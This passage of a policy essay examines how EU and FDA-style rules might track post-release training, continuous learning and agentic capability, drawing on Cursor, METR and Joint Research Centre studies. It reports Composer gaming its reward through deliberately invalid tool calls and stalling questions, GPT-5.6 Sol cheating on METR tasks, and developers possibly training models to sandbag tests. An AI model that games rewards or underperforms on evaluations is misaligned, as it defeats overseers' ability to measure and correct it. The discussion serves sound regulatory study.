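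It is also unclear who is responsible for a modification that stays below the threshold. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider is, even if it had nothing to do with the change, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. The Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the provider what they did, so the firm suggests that the license require this and include audit rights and limits on permitted modifications. These terms are hard to combine with open release because a developer can lose its open-source exemption if its license restricts modification, although the Commission accepts proportionate safety terms.

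Hacker and Holweg think responsibility should pass to the firm that made a substantial change. Otherwise, they argue, someone could fine-tune a powerful model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result. Their argument applies equally to a tool that someone else has trained into an agent.

### How much later training can change a model

Lawyers at DLA Piper, writing on the firm's blog Technology's Legal Edge, report seeing institutions fine-tune open-weight models, rapidly and materially changing their capabilities with datasets that were not particularly large and far less than a third of the original compute. They conclude that a "significant change" could happen well below the one-third threshold. They give no figures and name no models, but published work supports them. Putta and colleagues' restaurant-booking agent began as a released Llama model, and their training more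 than quadrupled its success rate. The one-third test is only an indicator, so the Commission could treat a much smaller run as significant, but a firm deciding whether to file is still likely to check the threshold first.

The largest well-documented case is Cursor's Composer series. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor first continued pre-training the model, mostly on code, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on software tasks. The environments closely copied Cursor's own product and included tools to edit files, run commands and search the web.

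| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (tasks from Cursor's own engineers) | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (software repair) | 65.1 | 73.7 |

These scores come from Cursor's own test setup. Moonshot's figures for Kimi K2.5 are higher, at 50.8 on Terminal-Bench and 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor describes the two models as similar on SWE-bench Multilingual. The largest gain is on CursorBench, but that is a private test resembling the product Composer was trained for. The Terminal-Bench gain is the most convincing because it is still almost 11 points against Moonshot's figure.

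Continued pre-training, as well as reinforcement learning, can improve an agent. In a side experiment on a smaller Qwen model, Cursor varied the amount of continued pre-training and then ran identical reinforcement learning on each version. The versions that had learned to predict code better also earned higher rewards. A form that covered only reinforcement learning after release would leave out this earlier stage.

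Cursor gives no FLOP total for Composer 2. A rough comparison is possible for its next model, Composer 2.5, which started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights, because Cursor attributes 85% of that model's compute to additional training and reinforcement learning. Build Fast with AI (2026), a vendor's blog and so a weaker source, divides the remaining 15% equally between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. If that is right, Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute as went into the original model, or 17 times the one-third threshold.

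Composer 2.5 would therefore fall under the Commission's rule. In July 2025 the Commission called the threshold forward-looking and expected few modifications to meet it. Within a year, at least one commercial product appears to have passed it by a wide margin. The rule can cover a company that uses this much compute, but it would still miss a firm that used 10²⁴ FLOP to turn Norwell's tool into an office agent.

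### Certificates tied to exact weights

One remedy is to issue the certificate for a specific set of weight files, identified by their fingerprints. Any further training changes the fingerprints, so the certificate no longer matches, regardless of who did the training or what they called it. A customer buying a modified copy of Norwell's model could see at once that it was not certified.

The main objection is that harmless changes also alter the fingerprint. Storing the weights in a more compact format to save memory changes the file without any further training. Developers also fix faults, and making every fix wait for a new certificate would give them a reason to leave faults in place. An exception for format conversions would solve the first problem, because the certifier could repeat the conversion and check that it produced the same file.

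Frequent updates are harder to accommodate. While training Composer 2, Cursor sent new weights after every training step to the servers generating the model's practice attempts. The compressed changes came to a few gigabytes for a trillion-weight model. A company with this equipment could probably update a product daily, and the fingerprint would show only that something had changed.

### Renewal after further training

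Under a second remedy, the certificate stays valid after small changes, but the developer must renew it after any further reinforcement learning. Norwell would have to declare its office training before releasing the result, even though that training used only 2.4% of the declared compute. The phrase "any further reinforcement learning" has the same faults as the algorithm wording discussed earlier, so the improved episode wording would work better, with a separate question about imitation of agent transcripts.

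Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third threshold as a baseline and adding a "consequence scan", a short structured check for major new risks. A firm whose scan found such risks would count as a provider however little compute it had used. Hacker and Holweg also considered treating all fine-tuning as substantial unless full testing showed otherwise, but thought this too heavy a burden for small firms. The scan is less of a burden, but it depends on the firm's judgment, and a company adding office skills might honestly see no major risk in them. A tool-only rule would leave less room for disagreement because it would depend on facts about turns, tools and rewards.

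Think tank research on the AI Act also favors factual triggers. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that a modification can move a system into a stricter risk category, and that general-purpose and agentic systems are especially difficult cases because their intended purpose is harder to pin down. A developer can always describe a system's purpose as unchanged, but it is much harder to deny that the latest training run allowed forty turns with a command line.

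Renewal relies on the developer to report its own training, so it works best with fingerprints. The regulator can see from a changed fingerprint that something changed, and the developer explains the change in a new entry. For a conversion or a minor fix, one line would be enough. Hacker and Holweg's proposed database of models and modifications could hold these entries, and would also let a regulator trace a chain of modifiers that would not appear in any single firm's filing.

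### Approval before each run

The strictest remedy would require permission before training starts. The developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the planned run was acceptably safe. The regulator could then stop the developer from training a tool into an agent, whereas renewal can only stop the agent from being sold. Approval would also cover models that a company trains only for its own use, and it would let the regulator examine risks during training, such as a practice environment being connected to the internet. Cursor, for example, sends all internet traffic from its environments through a service that limits what the model can reach.

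The European Union has a partial precedent for filing in advance. The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total compute before the large pre-training run and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. It reasons that developers have to plan and allocate compute before the run anyway. Providers only have to notify the Commission, and can train the model while it reads the filing.

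Post-training is less predictable. During Composer 2's reinforcement learning, Cursor monitored the model for unwanted behavior and sometimes added rewards to correct it, for instance when the model began writing its reasoning in code comments or using only the command line. A regulator that had approved the original rewards would have to decide whether each correction needed new approval. It could instead approve limits on things such as tools, number of turns and outside connections, and let the developer adjust everything else.

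Approval would also take time. If it took four weeks, a developer that releases monthly updates would almost always have an application pending. Large companies could plan around this more easily than small ones.

| Remedy | Norwell's own update | Customer trains through Norwell's service | Outside firm trains released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate tied to exact weights | Ends with any change | Doesn't extend to the customer's version | Doesn't extend to the firm's version |
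| Renewal after agentic training | Norwell files a new entry | Norwell can file from its own logs | Works only if the duty falls on the firm |
| Approval before each run | Regulator can stop the run | Norwell can refuse to start without approval | Very hard to enforce |

Renewal combined with fingerprints would be enough for most updates, including Norwell's. Approval makes more sense for a small number of runs, such as those that let a model practice on live systems, where waiting until the end of the run would be too late. Neither can do much about a firm that downloads the weights, trains them on rented chips and never sells the result. A certifier worried about this would need to act before Norwell publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

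## Learning during deployment

A rule that requires renewal after further training works when training comes in separate runs, because the developer knows when to file. In Norwell's last stage, learning from live use, there is no obvious time to file because the weights change a little at a time while customers use the model. The training data also don't exist until customers produce them.

A system can also change during use without any training in the ordinary sense. The table lists four ways this happens, starting with the one least like training.

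| | What changes | What persists | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written memory and skills | Text files or small programs that the system feeds to the model | The files, until someone deletes them | Readable files; the weights and their fingerprint stay the same |
| Test-time training | A temporary copy of the weights, or an adapter, for one task | Nothing, unless the developer saves the copy | None, unless the software logs the update |
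| Scheduled retraining on user interactions | The main weights, every few weeks or months | The new version, for every customer | A dataset, training logs and a version number |
| Continuous reinforcement learning from live use | The main weights, every few hours | Each new version, which builds on the last | Many saved versions and reward records, if the developer keeps them |

### Memory and skills with fixed weights

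A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless the software around it saves information and supplies it again. Developers therefore let the system write notes. Suppose Norwell's model fails to enter an invoice because a customer's accounting program rejects dates that start with the month. The model saves a note about this, and the software adds the note to the prompt the next time an invoice comes up. A skill is a longer note, such as a procedure or short program, that the model can reuse.

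Norwell could truthfully report no further training, because the model's weights have not changed. But with its notes, the system might now finish a forty-step task that it failed last week. Notes probably help most with tasks like the ones they describe, since they don't make the model better at using notes. They can still supply some of what agentic training teaches, such as how to recover from a particular error.

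If Norwell copied the same folder of skills to every customer, it would work much like a software update, but every fingerprint would still match. Saved records of finished tasks are also training data. In a few days, a busy customer could produce the hundred or so episodes that Yang and colleagues' model needed.

A list of components could cover memory if it recorded whether the system can write files that it later loads, how long it keeps them, and whether they are shared between customers. The certifier would then need to test the product with many stored files as well as with none.

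### Test-time training

In test-time training, the software builds a small training set from the current task, such as worked examples the customer supplied and variations on them. It trains an adapter or a copy of the model's weights on this set, answers the question, and throws the changed weights away.

Each update uses very little compute. If Norwell's 400-billion-weight model made ten passes over 20,000 tokens of examples, the architecture-based formula gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10⁵), or 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about one part in 90 million of the model's total. A million such tasks a day would use 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the compute of Norwell's entire live-use stage, yet no copy of the model would have learned from more than one task. Erben and colleagues' rule for merged branches suggests counting the shared base once and adding only the compute each copy added.

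Fingerprints help less here because the weights change in the server's memory after the certified file has loaded and passed the check. An inspector would need software that recomputes the fingerprint after each task to confirm that the system has gone back to the certified weights. If Norwell keeps a changed copy, even for one customer, it has carried out an ordinary training stage and should declare it. A single setting may determine whether a copy is kept, so the declaration should state that setting.

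### Retraining on a schedule

According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), most language model providers train on fixed datasets or use paid labelers, and release a new named version every few months. Developers can also retrain on logs of customers' interactions on the same schedule. Renewing the declaration with each release works well for this kind of training, because each release has a dataset, a training run and a version number that the developer can report.

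User data can also change a product through a second, much smaller model. Jain cites a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, which found that it scored each suggestion using 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor's best guess is that the score estimated the chance that the user would accept. A developer could retrain a filter like this every week without changing the language model. The filter's effect on agency would be slight, but a similar filter could control when a model may act without asking, so the list of components should include it.

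### Cursor's reinforcement learning from users

Cursor trains the main model on live responses instead. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company applies a policy-gradient update, with a reward that depends on whether the user accepts the suggestion. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is then

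$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

where p is the chance that the user accepts. The model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further ones.

This method needs data generated by the current weights, so Cursor has to deploy each new version to users before it can train the next. In September 2025 a cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes on similar traffic, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer that they didn't accept.

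Tab offers one suggestion and the user decides whether to accept it, so the improved episode wording wouldn't treat training Tab as agentic training. It would cover training Composer, which edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. A cycle takes about five hours, so running cycles back to back could produce about 1,750 versions a year.

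In tests that compared versions on live users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays by 10.3%. Cursor measured these modest gains itself, and its account doesn't give the number of users or cycles behind them. Cursor says it trains this way because it can simulate a programmer's computer quite well but not the programmer.

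Jackson and colleagues report two faults that show why a description written in advance would soon be out of date. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward. The regulator would presumably welcome that correction, but it would have made any declaration that described the original reward wrong.

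Cursor expects future agents to work for hours before a user responds, so rewards would depend on longer chains of actions. It is also exploring versions specialized for particular organizations, which could split one lineage into a branch for each large customer. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the basic loop that learns from accepted and rejected code completions and compares the new model with the old one before release.

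### "Prior to deployment"

Recital 111 in the EU AI Act's preamble describes cumulative compute in terms of activities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. On a narrow reading, Norwell could leave out both its office training and its learning from live use, which total 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. However, the recital uses the word "includes", so its examples need not be a complete list.

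The annex to the European Commission's guidelines quotes this recital and sets a broader rule, under which providers should generally count all compute that "contributed or will contribute" to the model's capabilities, and in particular any that directly contributes to updating its weights. The rule does not depend on the release date, so it closes most of the counting gap for continuous reinforcement learning, although a court could still prefer the narrow reading.

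The annex is less clear about the other cases. Written memory doesn't update weights and improves the system more than the model, so it probably doesn't count. Test-time training updates weights, but a provider could argue that an updated copy it soon deletes was never "the model".

It is also unclear how to count the computation that generated users' conversations. The conversations resemble private synthetic data, for which the annex counts discarded samples too. Suppose Norwell's 2 × 10²³ FLOP covers only the weight updates. By the rule of thumb that training on a token takes three times as much computation as generating it, generating the same conversations adds about 7 × 10²². If Norwell trained on one conversation in ten and had to count the other nine as discarded samples, generation would add nearly 7 × 10²³. Counting this computation seems hard to justify, since the customers would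 have had those conversations anyway.

Even if everyone agrees on the total, a more serious problem is that Norwell couldn't list in advance the conversations its system will learn from. The words "will contribute" require a forecast, and Norwell could forecast how much computing its live learning will use next year, but not the conversations themselves. Erben and colleagues also point out that frequent updates make it harder to tell a new model from a modified one, so a regulator may not have a clear moment at which to ask for the list. Before release, a developer can declare at most the procedure by which the system will learn and limits on that procedure.

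### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves procedures of this kind for medical devices. A manufacturer must normally apply again before making a significant change to an approved device. Since December 2022, under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, it can file a predetermined change control plan with its application. Once the FDA approves the plan, changes consistent with it need no new application. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get approval for an inadequate product by promising to improve it.

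The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a presentation of its guidance for devices that use AI, divides a plan into three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** what will change, whether the software makes the change automatically or a person does, and whether it reaches all devices or only some.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test against criteria fixed in advance, and release the update. It must keep the test data separate.
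- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together, compared with the unmodified device.

The National Law Review notes that the guidance covers changes the software makes automatically, sometimes called continuous learning. However, a plan should contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and all of them must keep the device within its intended use. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission.

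One of the FDA's examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining to make detection faster, as long as the system's sensitivity and specificity (how reliably it flags cancers and clears healthy tissue) stay above a set level. The manufacturer retrains it by the approved method, and it becomes 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy. The manufacturer records the change in its own files and doesn't have to apply again. To sell a version for use with a different dose of the imaging drug, however, it must file a new submission, because the plan didn't mention the dose. The August 2025 guidance includes a flowchart for such decisions (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

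### A plan for Norwell

Norwell could file a similar plan with its training declaration. As it stands, its live learning rewards customers' completed tasks, which depend on several actions, so it counts as agentic under the improved wording and would take the product outside its certificate as a tool. Norwell could apply for approval as an agent, or it could limit what the model learns from:

| Part of the plan | What Norwell commits to before release |
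|---|---|
| Purpose | Better answers to questions about office software |
| Data | Responses from customers of the certified product only |
| Reward | Whether the customer accepts a single answer |
| Tools | Search and reading files, with nothing that changes files or sends messages |
| Tests before each update | Answers no worse than the certified version's; a score on separate agent tasks no more than 5 points higher |
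| Size | At most one update a week and 10²³ FLOP in total |
| Fallback | A saved copy of the certified version, ready to restore |

Norwell would log each update, recording the weights' fingerprints, the reward rule in force and the number of conversations used. The regulator could then check the log against the plan without reading customers' messages. Norwell would also have to report any correction to the reward. The FDA can similarly require manufacturers to notify it when a device doesn't function as intended under its plan.

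The ceiling on agent tasks has no real equivalent at the FDA, which mainly wants performance not to fall. Under a tool-only rule, an unexpected improvement can be the problem. Norwell would have to compare every update with the certified version, because small gains add up. On a test of 500 tasks with a success rate around 30%, chance moves the score by about 2 points. A gain of a tenth of a point from one update would be too small to detect, but a hundred such updates would add 10 points. At Cursor's fastest pace, a hundred updates would take three weeks. Medical device law uses a similar fixed reference. A manufacturer claiming that a new device is equivalent to an older one must compare it with the older device as first cleared or approved, before any changes under a plan.

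### Where the comparison fails

Much of the FDA's system depends on a medical device having an intended use. If that use is finding lesions in a scan, a reviewer can tell when a proposed change goes beyond it. A general model has no single use. If Norwell described its product's use as "helping with office work", almost any new ability would fit, so the plan has to rely on limits on the tools, turns and rewards.

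The requirement to list a few specific changes is also hard to meet. The law firm King & Spalding, writing about the FDA's 2024 draft for devices in general, stresses that a plan should not list every change a manufacturer might make. Continuous reinforcement learning adjusts all the weights at once, and no plan for Composer would have listed deliberately broken tool calls. Tests fixed in advance would catch such behavior only if someone had thought to look for it. Cursor noticed the fall in editing by monitoring live use, so a plan for a general model would need monitoring as well as tests.

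The FDA's tests also depend on knowing the right answer, which is possible because doctors can eventually establish whether a patient had cancer. Users' approval is less reliable, since a customer may accept an answer because it sounds convincing, and a model that learns from acceptance could get better at sounding convincing. The separate test tasks offer some protection, but they would cover only a small part of what people ask a general model to do.

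For a product like Tab, with one kind of action and a clear yes or no from the user, a plan could work much as it does for an imaging system. A general agent is harder, because a tool-only plan would exclude the long tasks it would learn most from. If a regulator allowed such learning at all, under a license for agents, it would probably have to approve it a few weeks at a time and test the current version before letting it continue.

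## Triggers based on method, capability or company

A plan like Norwell's limits what a system may learn, but a developer writes one only if it has to file. A trigger is the fact that makes a declaration, or a new one, compulsory. A legislature could base the trigger on how the model was trained, what it can do, or who made it.

### Method: a fact the developer knows in advance

Under a method trigger, Norwell would have to file whenever anyone gave its model agentic training. The most developed argument for this kind of trigger is about training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, points out that compute is objective, and that developers can estimate it before training and regulators can verify it afterwards. Much of this also applies to agentic training. Norwell's contractor had to choose the tools,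 the turn limit and the reward before it could start, and its logs recorded those choices. A regulator could therefore step in before the model had the skill, and an honest developer would rarely have to guess whether it had to file.

Relabeling could get around a poorly worded method trigger, for instance if a contractor taught browser skills through preference optimization. Even a well-worded trigger goes out of date. The same article describes fine-tuning and similar enhancements as far less compute-intensive than pre-training, and notes that estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run. By 2026 Cursor was using more compute for post-training than had gone into pre-training its base model, so a rule that counted only the final pre-training run would have missed over half of the total.

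Better algorithms have a similar effect on thresholds. The article cites research finding that algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP three years later using about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The article recommends treating a threshold as a filter that leads to closer examination, and giving someone the power to update it.

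### Capability: whatever gave the model the skill

A capability trigger would apply to Norwell's product if it could finish long office tasks, whether the skill came from an adapter, a merge or a folder of saved notes. This matters because training records don't reliably predict what a model can do. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP of training. According to *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, people may also understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

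Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, show what such a trigger might look like. Their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre argues that test scores are potentially more robust than FLOP because they reflect the quality of the training data, and that developers run most of the tests anyway. It combines four scores, each between 0 and 1:

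$$\text{Score} = 2.60\,M + 3.27\,G + 2.30\,H + 1.98\,P - 5.25$$

- M is the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge.
- G is the score on GPQA-diamond, which has graduate-level science questions.
- H is the score on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.
- P is the score on HumanEval, which asks for short programs.

A model counts as highly capable if it scores at least as well as a reference model that the regulator picks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, the threshold is 0.99.

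A regulator that relied on the trial run would have exempted DeepSeek's R1, a strong reasoning model. R1 scored −2.66, below a Llama model with 8 billion weights, because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues say their test setup for R1 was broken and that a real version would have to be far more rigorous.

The proposal would also need changes before it could support a tool-only rule. To save money, it exempts any model that scores below an illustrative threshold of 65% on MMLU-Pro from the remaining tests, and the agent tests come last. A small model that was good at using software but poor at answering science questions would be exempted before anyone tested it as an agent.

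### Time horizons as a legal measure

The time horizon is the nearest thing to a ready-made measure of agency. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large collection and has the model attempt the same tasks as an agent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. In simplified form:

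$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

- P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t.
- h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.
- k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

If h is 8 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. A statute that applied to models with "a time horizon above four hours" would cover this model if the horizon were measured at a 50% success rate but not at 80%, so the statute would have to specify the rate.

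The measure is less reliable for the strongest models. METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using until November 2026. In January, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more. When a model solves most of the long tasks, few are left to show the limit of its ability. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

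OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different problem because it cheated on some of the tasks. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways and considered none of the results robust.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

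If a law set its threshold at a 16-hour horizon, whether it covered GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on the scoring rule. Under METR's standard method, a model that cheated more often would get a lower horizon and might not be covered.

A tool-only rule might not need such a high threshold. If it treated anything above two hours as an agent, it would cover GPT-5.6 Sol under all three methods, because the lowest interval starts at 5 hours. Readings near two hours should also be much steadier than those near the task collection's limit, because the collection has plenty of shorter tasks.

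Choosing the tasks is harder. METR (2026) wrote in a January note that horizons are fairly similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen. A model with a ten-hour horizon on software might manage only 6 to 15 minutes of screen-based work, so Norwell's agent could be above a two-hour threshold on software tasks and far below it on screen-based ones. Statistical choices also matter. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for uncertainty in the human times could cut the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

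Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such scores exaggerate what models can do at work, citing internal data from OpenAI and Google. He thinks tests favor tidy tasks that a program can grade. He credits METR with working on this gap, including in a report published the same day as his essay. That report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, is a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The tasks in the new collection are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on work that needs judgment. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

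In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a second-hand account, Faisal (2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, so if a regulator took a year to agree on a test, the test would already need much longer tasks.

### Who runs the tests, and what they can establish

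Any capability trigger gives some developers a reason to want low test scores. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe two ways to get them. A developer can train a model to underperform on the chosen tests, or run it in a way that doesn't bring out its full ability. They suggest banning training on the test questions and replacing the developer's score with the regulator's if the regulator gets a much higher score by the same method. They also expect reputation to deter cheating, because a low score makes a product look weak. That deterrent would probably fail under a tool-only rule, since a company selling a tool would be happy to advertise that it scored low on autonomy.

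Independent testers would help, but they depend on the companies they test. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and no law requires companies to use them. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Even so, Conrad Stosz, who chairs an evaluators' industry group, considers evaluation results among the best evidence available on AI safety.

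Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. She wants outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

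She writes about loss of control, but her argument also applies to the choice of trigger. If a developer could avoid filing by asserting that its model can't act independently, the regulator would receive the kind of claim she describes. The claim that "no training stage allowed more than four turns" is narrower, and one line in a log could disprove it. A method trigger therefore relies less on a young science, but the number of turns is a poor guide to how the finished model behaves.

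### A measure of how much a model has changed

A capability trigger could also determine when a developer has to file again. A changed fingerprint shows that Norwell's weights are different, but not whether the difference matters. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another Joint Research Centre study, proposes comparing the model's behavior before and after the change. The study was written by outside experts and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

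They would score both versions in four broad domains and add up the differences:

$$d(C_o, C_a) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|$$

- C_{o,i} is the original model's level in domain i.
- C_{a,i} is the altered model's level in the same domain.

If d exceeded a threshold, the altered version could count as a new model. Suppose Norwell trained two versions of its certified model, one on mathematics and one on office software. The domains below come from *A framework for general-purpose AI model categorisation*, a companion study, but the levels are invented.

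| Domain | Certified model | After mathematics training | After office training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Comprehension and expression | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Conceptualization, learning and abstraction | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| **Distance from certified model** | | **1.0** | **0.3** |

With a threshold of 0.5, the version trained on mathematics would count as a new model, but the office agent wouldn't. None of the four domains measures acting over many turns. If a fifth domain did, and office training raised the score in it from 1.5 to 3.5, the agent's distance would be 2.3.

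Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this formula partly because changes in the same direction add up. Ten monthly updates that each moved the model by 0.03 in the same direction would add up to a distance of 0.3, so splitting the training wouldn't help Norwell. They also considered using only the largest difference, which can reveal a big jump in one ability. If the domains included agency, that version would suit a tool-only rule well, because small changes in other domains wouldn't affect the result.

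The alternative they describe, CAPA, compares the two versions' answers to individual multiple-choice questions:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

- c_obs is how often the two versions agree, taking account of the probability each gives to every option.
- c_exp is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree by chance.

If the versions agree 80% of the time and chance would produce 50%, κ is 0.6. A score of 1 would mean they always agree. CAPA can detect narrow changes if the questions concentrate on the right subject. But an agent's work isn't multiple choice, and nobody had tested its extension to other formats.

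The study sets no threshold for either measure because it considers that a policy decision and lacked data on how many altered models each threshold would affect. It prefers the broad profile because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by their range, but acknowledges that this profile wouldn't register an improvement at a few specific tasks. That would be a serious gap under a tool-only rule. The profile also leaves out propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. It treats tools, prompts and remembered conversations as changes to the system, not to the model, so Norwell's saved notes wouldn't count.

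Testing every altered model would be moderately burdensome, so the study looks for proxies that are easier to measure, such as the amount of compute or data used. It proposes varying one of these, measuring the change in profile across several models, and setting a threshold only if the proxy predicts the change. The results might show whether the EU's one-third compute figure corresponds to a real change in ability. According to the study, no known technique can limit in advance how much fine-tuning will change a model's behavior, and one is unlikely to appear soon. A trigger based on capability would therefore still apply only after training had finished.

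### Company: regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models. It could apply to developers that spend more than a set amount a year on AI research and development or on compute. They think five to ten firms in the United States build the most advanced AI.

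Supporters of company triggers argue partly that powerful products now combine several models with other software, so no single model's properties describe the risk. Rules based on those properties also go out of date quickly, and a regulator may struggle to update them. Some dangers come from the company's conduct, such as poor protection of algorithmic secrets or a failure to notice insiders sabotaging its safety systems. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change so fast. A company trigger would also help with training declarations, because a covered developer could be required to report everything it trained, including adapters and models it never sold, without first deciding whether each one was an agent.

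A company-based trigger can leave out companies that train agents. Thomson Reuters, for example, spent about $40 million turning an open model into a research agent, which might not reach a threshold meant for a few very large companies. A new firm that starts from open weights never pays for pre-training. Ball had already described part of the problem in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He wrote that models with 8 billion weights matched GPT-4 on key tests 18 months after its release. He was arguing against compute thresholds, but if small models catch up that fast, the small companies this trigger leaves out can too.

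Ball and Ramakrishnan could reply that they are concerned with new dangers, which should appear first at the largest developers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that a period with only a few developers at the frontier may give others time to prepare defenses before the abilities spread. This is a good reason to watch the largest firms most closely, but it doesn't help much with a tool-only rule, because a booking agent from a ten-person company is as much an agent as one from a large company. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that their approach should be the only one.

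### How the EU combines compute with capability

The EU uses a compute figure to identify most models, but evidence about capability can override that figure. The European Commission applies this approach to two questions.

| Question | Compute figure | What takes a model out | What brings a model in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a general-purpose model? | More than 10²³ FLOP, for a model that generates language, or images or video from text | It can competently do only a narrow set of tasks | It used less compute but can competently do a wide range of tasks |
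| Does it pose systemic risk? | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The provider shows that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, or otherwise poses no systemic risk | The Commission designates it |

For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech is above the first figure, but the Commission says it isn't a general-purpose model. A general-purpose model below that figure is meant to be equally exceptional.

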